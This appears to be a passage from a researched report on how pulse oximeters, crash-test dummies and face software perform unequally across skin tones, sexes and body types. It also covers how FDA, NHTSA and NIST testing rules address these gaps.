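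This could happen if an oximeter's error grows as oxygen falls. If true saturation drops from 94% to 90% while the reading drops from 95% to 92%, the oximeter records a four-point fall as three points, which may not count as an event. But the Black participants' oxygen may really have fallen less, and airflow measurements can't rule that out.

### Organ failure and death

The largest study of more serious outcomes, *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Wong, Charpignon and colleagues, 2021), covered 87,971 patients at 215 US hospitals and linked hidden low oxygen to organ dysfunction and death. According to the summary in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, patients with hidden low oxygen died in hospital more often in every racial group, with the largest difference among White patients,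 at 11.1%. A study of 26,603 intensive care patients by Henry and colleagues, listed in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, also found more deaths among patients with hidden low oxygen. In that study, 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients had hidden low oxygen.

We can't tell from these deaths how many people the oximeters harmed. Wong and colleagues compared patients with hidden low oxygen to all other patients, many of whom had plenty of oxygen. People with low oxygen are more likely to die even if the oximeter shows it correctly. Finding the effect of the oximeter's error requires comparing patients whose low oxygen was hidden with patients whose low oxygen was visible, as Fawzy and colleagues did. They found no significant difference in deaths, though the odds were slightly lower in the hidden group (odds ratio 0.84, 0.71 to 1.01). The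 hidden group was probably less ill, so this result doesn't show that the errors were harmless.

Poor circulation is another complication because it makes oximeters less accurate and is common in dying patients. It might explain why the difference in deaths was largest among White patients. If errors in White patients come mostly from poor circulation, while many errors in Black patients come from skin pigment, an error would be a stronger sign of severe illness in a White patient.

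Trials in premature babies give a better reason to think that small differences in oxygen can matter. *Race, oxygen exposure, and retinopathy of prematurity* describes large trials in which higher oxygen targets led to more cases of an eye disease that needed treatment. Staff adjust a baby's oxygen according to an oximeter, so a reading that is too high could lead them to give less than they intended. That error might protect the baby's eyes, but too little oxygen has its own dangers.

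The link between oximeter error and hidden low oxygen is well established, and the link to later treatment is fairly well supported. The link to death is plausible, but nobody has measured its size.

### How a biased oximeter could pass the 2013 test

In the US, manufacturers follow guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale, when they test new oximeters. The 2013 guidance called for tests on at least ten healthy adults, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which summarises an article by Michael Lipnick, Odinakachukwu Ehie, Elizabeth Igaga and colleagues. Two of the adults or 15% of the group, whichever was larger, had to have dark skin. Under this guidance, most oximeters could pass with an A_RMS of up to 3% across all the volunteers together.

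Suppose a manufacturer tests ten people and takes the same number of readings from each. In the eight with light skin, the average error is zero and the standard deviation is 2 points. In the two with dark skin, the standard deviation is also 2, but the oximeter reads 4 points too high on average. The squared error is 0² + 2² = 4 for the first group and 4² + 2² = 20 for the second, so for everyone together

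A_RMS = √((8 × 4 + 2 × 20) / 10) = √7.2 = 2.7%

The oximeter passes, but its A_RMS in the two people with dark skin is 4.5%. A dark-skinned patient with a true saturation of 88% would typically get a reading of 92%.

To catch the bias reliably, the test has to compare skin-tone groups. Adding more people with dark skin isn't enough, because even if they supplied 30% of the readings, the pooled A_RMS would still be just under 3%.

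### The 2025 draft

The FDA's draft replacement, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025), adds such a comparison. It sorts volunteers by matching their foreheads to the ten tones of the Monk scale, and also uses the individual typology angle (ITA), the instrument-based measure of skin colour.

| | 2013 guidance | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | At least 10 | At least 150 |
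| Volunteers with dark skin | Two people or 15%, whichever is larger | At least 25% in Monk tones 8–10, half of them with a forehead ITA of −50° or lower |
| Pooled error (A_RMS) | Up to 3% for most sensors | Below 3%, including the upper end of the 95% confidence interval |
| Difference in average error between skin tones | No limit | Below 3.5 points at saturations of 70–85%, and below 1.5 points above 85% |

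The manufacturer has to check the last limit in two ways. One compares the average errors of people with light, medium and dark Monk tones. The other estimates how much the error changes over 100 degrees of ITA, with ITA measured where the sensor's light enters the skin. In both cases the whole confidence interval has to lie within the limit, so a study that is too small to give a precise estimate would not pass even if its average happened to be within the limit. The oximeter in the example above would fail because its four-point gap exceeds both limits.

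The draft also addresses less obvious ways to make an oximeter look better than it is. Volunteers whose data helped calibrate the oximeter should not take part in the test. Manufacturers should analyze data from everyone who enrolled and report how many readings were missing or invalid, which would show when the device failed to get a reading.

An oximeter that passes could carry a prominent statement that it performs comparably across skin tones, and the FDA would list it online. Manufacturers could also submit new data for oximeters already on sale. Undark reports that the FDA intends to review this data within 30 days if the device needs no substantial changes. The draft also recommends warning users that skin tone can affect accuracy, particularly at very low oxygen levels. According to its sample label, a reading of 90% may mean a true saturation anywhere from 87% to 93%.

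An oximeter that passes could still miss low oxygen more often in dark skin. Martin and colleagues' British study of home oximeters found much higher miss rates in dark skin even though the average gaps were 1.5 points or less. In the earlier example, where the oximeter missed 31% of low-oxygen cases in light skin, a gap of only 0.8 points, well inside the draft's limit, would raise the miss rate for dark skin to 46%. A regulator who cares about missed cases should ask for each group's miss rate at the thresholds doctors use, as well as the average error.

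In April 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also published a new edition of the main international standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026). It requires more volunteers with a wider range of skin pigment, lowers the maximum A_RMS and makes manufacturers determine the difference in error between skin tones. It replaces the 2017 edition, which the FDA's draft relies on for its laboratory procedure, so the FDA will probably have to update the draft.

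Manufacturers still advertise pooled figures. In July 2026 the FDA cleared a Philips sensor, and Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reported its accuracy as 1.6% A_RMS "across diverse skin tones". That is well below the 3% limit, but the figure alone can't show whether the sensor works equally well for everyone. An oximeter could score 1.6% even if it read 1.7 points too high on average in people with dark skin and had no average error in anyone else, assuming that 30% of readings came from people with dark skin and the standard deviation of the errors was 1.3 points in every group.

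### Could the new test do harm?

Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues call the draft a significant improvement but worry about its effects. Few laboratories can safely lower volunteers' oxygen and draw arterial blood, and a study of 150 people would take up much of their capacity. According to Medical Brief, they expect only one or two manufacturers could run such studies soon. The others might leave the market, and those that stayed might test their new models first and push hospitals into expensive upgrades. If oximeters became more expensive or harder to get, some patients would have a less accurate way of checking their oxygen, or none at all.

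RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, also objected to the figure of 150 participants. The group called it arbitrary, argued that the FDA had based it on data from a device with borderline performance, and compared it with the 24 participants that the group said ISO recommends.

Manufacturers stand to gain from cheaper tests, but they have a good argument here, because the number of volunteers a study needs depends on the oximeter. If its readings have little scatter and hardly differ between skin tones, a smaller study can show that the gap is within the limit, whereas a borderline oximeter may need more than 150 people. Lipnick and colleagues therefore suggest an adaptive study, in which the manufacturer decides how many people to add as results come in. The FDA's draft already mentions this option,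 but Lipnick and colleagues want the draft to specify the minimum number of volunteers. An adaptive study could keep the strict limits on differences between groups without making every manufacturer pay for 150 volunteers.

They also criticise the draft as too lenient. Only half of the darkest group must have an ITA of −50° or lower, so a study could meet the enrolment rules with just 12.5% of its volunteers having objectively dark skin. The draft lets manufacturers keep warming volunteers' hands, which improves blood flow and strengthens the signal, though it asks them to report how strong the pulse signal was. Some data suggest that warming can hide differences between skin tones, which would fit the laboratory finding that miss rates differed little between skin tones when blood flow was strong. The draft also doesn't require tests on patients.

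Hospitals may also trust the FDA's list of approved oximeters too much. Lipnick and colleagues note that the limits on differences between skin tones came largely from preliminary data on one or two oximeters. They doubt that doctors will read a package insert, and they would prefer a code on the oximeter that links to its test results.

Many home users would get no benefit from the new test because the draft doesn't cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review before sale. Manufacturers don't intend these oximeters for medical decisions, but Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School told Undark that people may use them to decide whether to see a doctor.

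### Why the rules took so long

Jubran and Tobin reported larger oximeter errors in Black patients in 1990, but the FDA did not propose a limit on how much accuracy can differ between skin tones until 2025. The delay before 2013 is hard to explain fully, though several features of the problem probably made it easy to neglect.

The early laboratory evidence didn't look alarming, and researchers needed large sets of hospital records to show how often patients with normal-looking readings had low blood oxygen. Doctors treating individual patients were unlikely to discover this, since a reassuring reading gives them little reason to take the blood sample that would reveal the error.

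The approval process was also poorly suited to finding the problem. Manufacturers bring most new oximeters to the US market by showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If the older oximeter reads too high in dark skin, a new one with the same fault can still be equivalent to it. The 2013 guidance added people with dark skin to the tests, but two volunteers are too few to estimate a group's average error, and the pass mark didn't depend on that average. According to a researchers' letter described in Undark, manufacturers discussed testing across skin tones somewhat more often after 2013, although most testing still seemed to involve people with light skin.

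Covid made the problem harder to ignore because millions of people came to depend on oximeters, often with a fixed threshold for treatment. In December 2020, Sjoding and colleagues published their letter on hidden low oxygen, and the FDA issued a safety warning two months later. The agency helped set up hospital studies in 2022, consulted expert panels in November 2022 and February 2024, and published a discussion paper between the two consultations. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA planned to publish its draft guidance in fiscal 2024 but missed that target.

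Some of this time went to scientific questions. The 2022 panel wanted a standard way to measure skin colour and more research on other causes of error, such as poor circulation. Researchers still disagree about why pigment affects some oximeters and not others. But the FDA could have required manufacturers to report errors separately for each skin tone without settling any of these questions.

The draft is still not final. Public comments closed in March 2025, and FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", behind two lists of higher priorities. In October 2026, the agency made finishing it a second-tier priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA generally aims to act on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of comments, which for this draft would be March 2028. The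 2013 guidance stays in place until the FDA finishes the new one. Even the final version will be a recommendation, and manufacturers will be free to propose another way to show that their oximeters are safe and effective.

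## What happened when car safety was tested on a male dummy?

Since the 1970s, engineers have developed seat belts and airbags using crash dummies, and the standard dummy represents a mid-size man. In comparable US crashes, women are more likely than men to suffer moderate injuries, especially to the feet and ankles. Women were also once much more likely to die, but that gap has nearly closed in recent cars. The choice of dummy probably explains part of the difference in injuries, though nobody has measured how much.

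The evidence is less direct than for pulse oximeters. Researchers can check an oximeter against blood from the same patient, but they can't repeat a real crash with a different person in the seat, so they have to compare thousands of crashes that differ in many other ways.

### From a crash to an injury estimate

A dummy's sensors measure accelerations, forces and how far the chest compresses. To find out what the readings mean for a person, researchers apply the same blow to the dummy and to donated human bodies, then check the bodies for injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, describes these paired tests in a report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026).

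The results give an injury risk curve, which converts a reading into the probability of a particular injury. A common form is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^((m − x) / s))

where x is the reading, m is the reading at which half of people would be injured, and s sets how gradually the risk rises. Suppose that for chest compression m is 50 mm and s is 6 mm. A crash that compresses the dummy's chest by 38 mm then carries a 12% risk of injury. A regulator decides how much risk to accept and uses the curve to find the highest reading a car may produce. The US frontal crash standard allows 63 mm of chest compression in the male dummy and 52 mm in the small female one.

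A curve is valid only for people like those whose bodies the researchers tested. If half of another group would be injured at 42 mm because their ribs are weaker, the same 38 mm means a 34% risk for them.

The dummy's weight also affects the car's design. Many seat belts have a load limiter, which lets out some webbing when the force on the belt gets too high. In a simplified example where the belt alone stops the body, a constant force of 4,000 newtons slows a 77 kg man at 52 m/s² and a 49 kg woman at 82 m/s². Reducing the force to about 2,550 newtons would slow her at 52 m/s², but the man would then travel 57% further forward and might hit the steering wheel. An engineer who tests only with the heavier dummy has no reason to notice that the belt applies more force than a lighter person needs.

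### The mid-size man and the small woman

The male dummy in US frontal tests is the Hybrid III, which stands 5 ft 9 in (175 cm) tall and weighs 170 lb (77 kg), according to the notes to *America needs fat dummies* (2026), a podcast episode. The female version is 4 ft 11 in (150 cm) and 108 lb (49 kg). It represents the 5th percentile, so only about one in twenty American women is smaller. Engineers made early female dummies by scaling down the mid-size male dummy, so they matched a woman's size but not the other ways female bodies differ from male ones.

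US regulators use both male and female dummies in crash tests, contrary to the myth that they tested cars only on men. In NHTSA's frontal star-rating test, the male dummy sits in the driver's seat and the small female dummy in the front passenger seat. The legal standard requires testing each dummy in both front seats, and NHTSA's side-impact tests include a small female dummy of a different design. In *Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety*, Prasad and Dalmotas (2026) trace this history through a 1997 change to the US frontal crash rules, which addressed serious and fatal injuries to women and children, and the advanced restraint rules of 2003 to 2006.

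The star rating's frontal test still has no female driver, although drivers sit behind a steering wheel and pedals that passengers don't have. None of these dummies represents a woman of average size either. Armstrong writes in *Comparative Analysis of Male and Female Thoracic Injury and Causation Trends* that it is somewhat common for manufacturers to use a model of the average man in her place.

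### Who gets injured

NHTSA researchers Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of injuries in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*. They combined two national samples of police-reported crashes, one from 2000–2015 and the other from 2017–2022, and built a separate statistical model for each of 25 injury outcomes in each of six crash categories, 150 in all. The models adjusted for up to 22 other factors, including the change in the car's speed, seat belt use, vehicle type, and the person's age, height and body mass index.

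Women had significantly higher odds of injury than men in 39 of the 150 models (26%), and men had significantly higher odds in none. The difference was not statistically significant in the other 111 models, where the estimated odds were higher for women in 81 and for men in 30.

If sex made no difference, chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results among 150 tests, probably including some that showed a higher risk for men. Instead, 39 showed a higher risk for women and none showed a higher risk for men, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the models overlap heavily. A broken ankle in a frontal crash counts as a foot and ankle injury, a lower-body injury and an injury of any kind, and it counts in all three again when the researchers pool the crash types. The 26% is therefore the share of overlapping tests that were significant, not a measure of how much more often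 women get hurt.

The odds ratios are more informative. An odds ratio of 1.46 means that women's odds of injury were 46% higher than men's after the adjustments. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| Injury | Frontal crashes | Rollovers | Front, side and rear crashes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | 1.55 (1.06–2.27) | 1.39 (1.18–1.63) |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 (0.94–1.45) | 1.61 (1.14–2.27) | 1.15 (0.97–1.35) |
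| Severe or worse | 1.03 (0.68–1.56) | 1.25 (0.91–1.71) | 0.98 (0.69–1.38) |
| Fatal | 0.82 (0.64–1.05) | 1.05 (0.72–1.53) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |

Outside rollovers, the gap between women and men is clear only when the count includes moderate injuries, and it disappears among the most severe ones. In frontal crashes, the gap was largest for foot and ankle injuries, where women's odds were 128% higher (interval 23% to 321%). Women's estimated odds of serious head injury in those crashes were 19% lower, but the interval was wide enough that their true odds could be lower or higher than men's.

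NHTSA announced the results as a "46% higher injury risk", but 46% is the increase in odds, and the increase in risk is slightly smaller. About 6.2% of the men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury. Raising their odds by 46% gives a risk of 8.8%, which is 42% higher. For rarer injuries, such as those to the foot and ankle, the two measures are almost the same.

Missing data make the size of the gap between women and men less certain. About 68% of people in the sample lacked at least one piece of information, and the change in the car's speed was missing for 47%. The researchers replaced each missing value with one from a randomly chosen similar case, did this ten times and combined the results. Without this step, the odds ratio for foot and ankle injuries in front, side and rear crashes combined was 4.22 instead of 2.17, and for any moderate or worse injury it was 1.85 instead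 of 1.39. Filling in values can obscure a real difference, but people with complete records may be unusual, so the true odds ratios could be nearer to either set of figures. In both analyses, women had significantly higher odds of these injuries.

The published results changed a lot after the researchers corrected a mistake. In a 2023 version of the study, they had left out everyone with no injury to the body part in question. For head injuries, this meant comparing people with moderate or worse injuries only with people who had minor ones. That comparison can show whose head injuries are worse, but not who is more likely to get one. In the 2023 version, women had higher odds for about as many body parts as men did. The correction moved the estimates towards higher odds for women.

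Age and body mass index were also associated with injury risk. Older people of both sexes had a higher risk of moderate to severe and fatal injuries in every type of crash except rollovers. A body mass index of 30 or more was often associated with a significantly higher risk, particularly in frontal crashes. Height had no significant association with 86% of the injuries studied. A test programme that added a female dummy of average age and build could therefore still miss much of the risk to older or heavier people of either sex.

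### Who dies

Most injuries in these crashes are not life-threatening, so deaths are a separate question. *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) compared the risk of death for women and men in the front seats, using US records of fatal crashes from 1975 to 2019. Women's risk was 18.3% higher in vehicles from model years 1960–2009, 6.3% higher in model years 2010–2020 and 2.9% higher in model years 2015–2020.

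News reports still use an older figure. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* repeats that women in the front seats are 17% more likely to be killed. That figure matches a 2013 NHTSA study in which most of the vehicles predated modern belts and airbags. It is fair for older cars but greatly overstates the average gap in new ones.

Young women may still face a larger gap. Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, estimated that in passenger car crashes from 2010 to 2020, a 25-year-old woman was 11.7% more likely to die than a man of the same age (4.0% to 20.7%). This is compatible with the 6.3%, since many cars that crashed in those years were built before 2010. But the 6.3% is an average over adults of all ages, so the gap could be larger for young adults.

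The fall in the fatality gap is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the case against dummies. Carmakers reduced the gap while still using the Hybrid III family, by adding equipment such as dual-stage airbags and belts with load limiters. One possible reason is that even a crude small female dummy is much better than none, because tests with it can reveal when an airbag hits a small person too hard. But the new equipment and the new female tests arrived at about the same time, so their effects can't be separated using the death records.

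### What the choice of dummy can explain

A 2019 study by Jason Forman and colleagues is probably the source of another popular figure, that women are 73% more likely than men to be seriously injured in a frontal crash. Among people wearing seat belts in the front row, women had 2.4 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, 1.7 times the odds of a serious or worse one and 3.8 times the odds of an ankle injury. But the researchers adjusted for relatively few differences between the crashes.

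The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, argues that those differences matter. Its *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* reports that more than 20% of the men had crashed in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men also tended to drive the heavier vehicles within each class. When the front of one car hits the rear or side of another, the driver of the striking car is at lower risk and is more often a man.

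Weight matters because of momentum. If a 2,000 kg pickup and a 1,400 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each and stay together, the pickup's speed changes by 41 km/h and the car's by 59 km/h. The crash is more violent for the car's driver, regardless of which dummy the car's designers used.

Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021), in *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, the IIHS study behind this argument, tried to remove such differences. Across frontal crashes in general, women had 3.1 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury and 1.9 times the odds of a serious or worse one. When the researchers kept only crashes between well-matched vehicles in which the airbag had gone off, women's odds of a serious or worse injury were about the same as men's (0.98 times), but they still had 2.2 times the odds of a moderate or worse one, mostly to the lower leg and foot. According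 to Automotive Fleet, a trade publication, IIHS concluded that crash tests alone will not solve the problem.

Differences between crashes can also make women's extra risk look smaller. In Craig and colleagues' data, 7.4% of women and 6.2% of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, so women's odds were about 21% higher before any adjustment. After adjustment, they were 46% higher. One likely reason is that the men behaved less safely. They were more often unbelted (17% of men and 14% of women across all crashes) and more often lost control of the car (11% and 8%). A raw comparison mixes the effect of this behavior with the protection men got from heavier vehicles.

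Even a perfect adjustment wouldn't show why women are hurt more often than men in the same crash. Their bones may break at a lower force. They may sit closer to the steering wheel, or the belt may be too stiff for them because designers tuned it on someone heavier. In an NHTSA review of fatal crashes involving people with modern belts and airbags, personal factors such as age, height, belt use and seat position played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men. A better dummy might lead designers to compensate for some of these factors, but that doesn't mean the old dummy caused them.

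One finding by Craig and colleagues fits the theory that seat belts are tuned for men, which predicts a larger injury gap between the sexes among people who wear them. In front, side and rear crashes combined, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 47% higher than men's among belted people. Among unbelted people they were 21% higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two estimates may differ by chance, and belted and unbelted people have different kinds of crashes.

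The two clearest injury gaps fit the theory less well. The US frontal standard sets no limit on foot or ankle forces for either dummy, so designers could neglect women's ankles without failing a test. Rollovers produced significant results for 14 of the 25 outcomes, more than any other type of crash, but NHTSA's rollover rating only estimates how easily a vehicle tips over and uses no dummy. In both cases, the lack of a suitable test may matter more than the sex of the dummy.

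Whiplash provides more direct evidence that the choice of dummy matters. Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, chose two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, that had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. They put average-sized female and male dummies in each seat and simulated a 16 km/h rear impact. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one sex do not adequately predict the other's response. Official rear-impact tests use only an average-sized male dummy. Two seats can't show how common the problem is, but a test that misses a known difference between seats could allow a worse design to pass.

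Carmakers that design for a wider range of bodies could provide the best test of the theory. Volvo Cars announced in October 2026 that research proves its cars protect women and men equally. The Polish magazine iMagazine, in *Przez dekady testy zderzeniowe faworyzowały mężczyzn* (2026), reports an 88% fall in risk and treats it as proof that official crash tests had failed for years. The fall alone doesn't prove this, because most carmakers' vehicles have become safer, and a fall at one company could have many causes. To blame the tests, researchers would need to compare the gap in protection between women and men in Volvos with the gap in similar cars whose makers relied on the standard dummies. Still, if Volvo's result holds up, cars can protect women and men equally despite differences in anatomy.

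### A dummy based on women's bodies

On 20 November 2025, the US government published the design of the THOR-05F, a new small female dummy for frontal crash tests. Its shape and response to impact are based on data from women. The U.S. Department of Transportation says in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025) that the dummy has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies. It should allow better estimates of injuries to the brain, chest, abdomen, pelvis and lower leg.

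Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA’s THOR-05F Development Update*, compared its responses with those of human bodies in the same tests. In their scoring system, a lower number means a more human response, and they aim for less than 2:

| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Legs and feet | 2.35 | 1.22 |
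| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The chest improved the most, but its score depends partly on data scaled to represent a mid-size man. For the upper chest, the researchers compared the dummy with data from six small women. For the lower chest, they used data from seven bodies that other researchers had scaled to a mid-size man, and scaled those results down again. The dummy's best chest score, 0.48, came from the lower chest, so the dummy closely matches a scaled-down man there, but a small woman's lower chest may respond differently.

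Making a dummy more humanlike can make it more fragile. In sled tests that simulated a 35 mph crash with the dummy in the rear seat, the ribs of a 2018 prototype bent permanently and some of its sensors broke. NHTSA redesigned the chest, which then survived the same test, though its score worsened from 1.4 to 1.5. The agency also ran 570 tests on several dummies in four laboratories to check that they gave consistent results, and the variation stayed below 10%.

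The department didn't give a price, and the podcast's notes say only that dummies with more sensors cost more. Testing adds to the expense, because a THOR-05F has to pass 24 tests with 66 separate requirements before a laboratory can use it in a crash. Smaller carmakers and laboratories may struggle to afford this, although they might save money if better measurements let them crash fewer prototypes.

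The government doesn't yet require anyone to use the THOR-05F female dummy. Carmakers may test with it voluntarily, but NHTSA has to publish a final rule before it can consider the dummy for star ratings or legal standards. NBC News expected it to be used in new-car tests in 2027 or 2028. In its 2026 report, NHTSA was still working on the injury risk curves and seating procedures and planned more crash tests in a range of cars. Until the curves are ready, engineers can measure how far the dummy's chest compresses but can't say which reading should fail a car. NHTSA proposed a rule for the new mid-size male dummy in 2023 and was still considering the public comments when it wrote the report, so the female dummy could also take longer than expected.

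The main criticism is that the THOR-05F still represents a very small woman. The "05" in its name means the 5th percentile, the same size class as the dummy it would replace, although NBC describes it as representing the average female. The argument for testing extremes is that a car that protects both a small woman and a mid-size man should protect people in between. This is reasonable when only size matters, and it lets a regulator cover many people with two dummies. But an average woman also differs from an average man in the shape of her pelvis and chest, and the results from the Saab and Audi seats give reason to doubt that one can predict her movements from his.

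NHTSA has not decided whether an average-sized female dummy is necessary. It is collecting data on how women of that size respond in frontal crashes, partly to answer this question. Developers outside the agency have already built a prototype for rear impacts, called EvaRID. A small female dummy for side impacts, the WorldSID-05F, is less developed than the THOR-05F because in early versions the chest responded unrealistically and the pelvic bones didn't stay inside the artificial flesh.

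### Testing bodies on a computer

No laboratory could afford a physical dummy for every combination of age, weight and shape. Engineers can instead use a computer model of the body, which divides the bones and soft tissue into many small pieces and calculates how each one moves and deforms. Once they have a good model, they can change the shape of its ribs or move its seat forward and run the crash again.

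NHTSA is supporting the development of a model of an average-sized woman. Its researchers have used models to study how injury risk differs among women of roughly average size and to look for belts and airbags that reduce brain and chest injuries in both sexes. In another study, they examined ankle injuries by varying the direction of the crash, the distance from the knee to the dashboard and the stiffness of the brake pedal. This work could separate causes that are hard to tell apart in crash records. For example, if a model of a woman's body breaks an ankle in both a man's seat position and a woman's, sitting further forward can't fully explain the injury.

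Computer models have the same weakness as dummies, because researchers need to check them against data from real bodies. If all the data on rib strength came from men, simulations of a thousand women could all contain the same error. NHTSA is therefore also collecting data from women aged 70 and over and women with a body mass index of 30 or more.

In Europe, simulations already count towards a car's rating. Under the changes Euro NCAP (2025) announced for 2026, frontal ratings cover a wider range of bodies, including older people, and combine full crashes with sled tests and simulations. The changes also give more weight to driver monitoring and more points to cars that adjust their belts and airbags to the occupant's build. Adjusting them could resolve the conflict over belt force, since the car could hold a light person more gently than a heavy one, but the car has to sense the occupant's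 build correctly before the crash.

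## Which bodies do cameras, optical sensors and electrodes read badly?

Face software more often fails to detect people with dark skin and more often mistakes one for another. Eye trackers work less well on people with glasses, mascara or drooping eyelids. Skin tone affects optical heart-rate sensors less, and less consistently, than it affects face software, but movement makes the sensors less accurate for everybody. Electrodes on the scalp make poor contact through thick, coarse or braided hair.

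The evidence is strongest for faces, because governments test face software on very large sets of photographs. Most of those tests concern recognition, or identifying whose face it is. An attention monitor instead has to find a face and then measure something about it, such as where the eyes point, so failures to find a face are more relevant than recognition errors.

### Finding a face

A face detector draws a box around each face in an image. It depends on contrast, such as the dark line of an eyelid against the skin around it. Dark skin reflects less light, so in a dim scene these differences in brightness can be too small to distinguish from the camera's noise.

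*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) tested commercial detectors on deliberately degraded photographs. Errors were about 25% more likely for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, and 60% more likely for people in dim light. The two oldest age groups had about 25% more errors than the two youngest. A follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), found that commercial and academic detectors did not differ systematically in the size of these gaps.

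Much larger gaps appeared when Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *SynPAIN*, ran FaceReader, a commercial program that measures facial expressions, on 10,710 portraits made by an image generator. Half showed neutral faces, and the rest showed people in pain or doing something else, such as laughing. FaceReader found no face in these shares of the images:

| Group | Neutral | In pain |
|---|---|---|
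| Black | 3.7% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 2.3% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| White | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Across all expressions, it failed on 6.8% of older faces and 1.2% of young ones. It also failed on 18.8% of Black men and 4.8% of Black women. The images were not the problem, since another program, Py-Feat, detected faces in them with an average confidence above 0.99.

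FaceReader failed to detect the face most often when the person was in pain, which is when a pain monitor would need to detect it. If a monitor recognized pain in 80% of cases where it found the face, failure rates like FaceReader's would lower that to 77% of all cases in White people and 56% in Black people. Testing only on images with a detected face would give 80% for both groups.

Face detection and pain scoring can fail for different groups of people. Taati and colleagues also tested a separate program that scores pain directly from the image. They measured how often it scored a random pain image higher than a random image without pain, where guessing would achieve 50%. The program did about equally well on Black and White faces (69.7% and 69.0%), but worse on older faces than on young ones (66.3% against 72.9%) and worse on men than on women (67.0% against 74.9%). Generated faces may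 differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector, so none of these figures would apply exactly to real patients.

Software rarely fails to detect a face in a good photograph. In a British police test with mostly sharp, front-facing pictures, it failed to extract a face from one image in 3,513. With harder images, the failure rate can depend on how the software is set up. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) compared images ranging from passport photos to CCTV video. One detector used alone found no face in 14.9% of the images, and adding a second cut that to 3.4%. One recognition system failed on 22% of images with its default settings because it ignored faces whose eyes were close together in the picture. Lowering the minimum eye distance cut the failures to 3.3%.

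### Confusing one person with another

*Gender Shades* (2018) made face software a public controversy. In it, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Classifying a person's sex is a different task from face recognition, which determines whether two photographs show the same person, though people often cite the study as evidence about face recognition.

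For the second task, a neural network turns each of two faces into a list of numbers and gives the pair a similarity score. If the score is above a cutoff, the software declares a match. It can wrongly match pictures of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two pictures of the same person (a missed match). Raising the cutoff reduces false matches but causes more missed ones.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of face recognition programs. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, missed matches depend strongly on picture quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin, overexpose fair skin, or view very tall and very short people from an awkward angle. False matches also occur in excellent pictures, when the software gives two strangers from one group a higher similarity score than two strangers from another. Too few training examples from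 a group can cause this.

False match rates in face recognition differ widely between demographic groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that NIST's top-performing program in March 2025 had a false match rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Averaged over the ten best programs, the rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The rate of missed matches varied much less between groups.

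Ratios this large partly reflect how rare false matches are. Suppose strangers' similarity scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is four standard deviations above the average. About one pair in 32,000 produces a false match, which is close to the overall rate NIST sets for this test. If another group's scores are one standard deviation higher, the cutoff is only three standard deviations above that group's average, and the rate rises to one in 740, or 43 times as high. If the cutoff were instead one standard deviation above the average, the same shift would raise the rate from 16% to 50%, only about three times as high. A driver monitor that makes errors often is therefore unlikely to show a 358-fold gap, although a threefold gap in common errors would do more damage.

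The figure of 358 is also an extreme chosen from many small groups. The Federation notes that dividing one noisy estimate by another amplifies the noise, that cameras may differ between countries, and that a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one face recognition company put the practical gap between racial groups at a factor of about 1.5. That estimate is a personal communication from someone with a commercial interest, but NIST's results may not reflect practice either, because its portraits differ from the images customers use.

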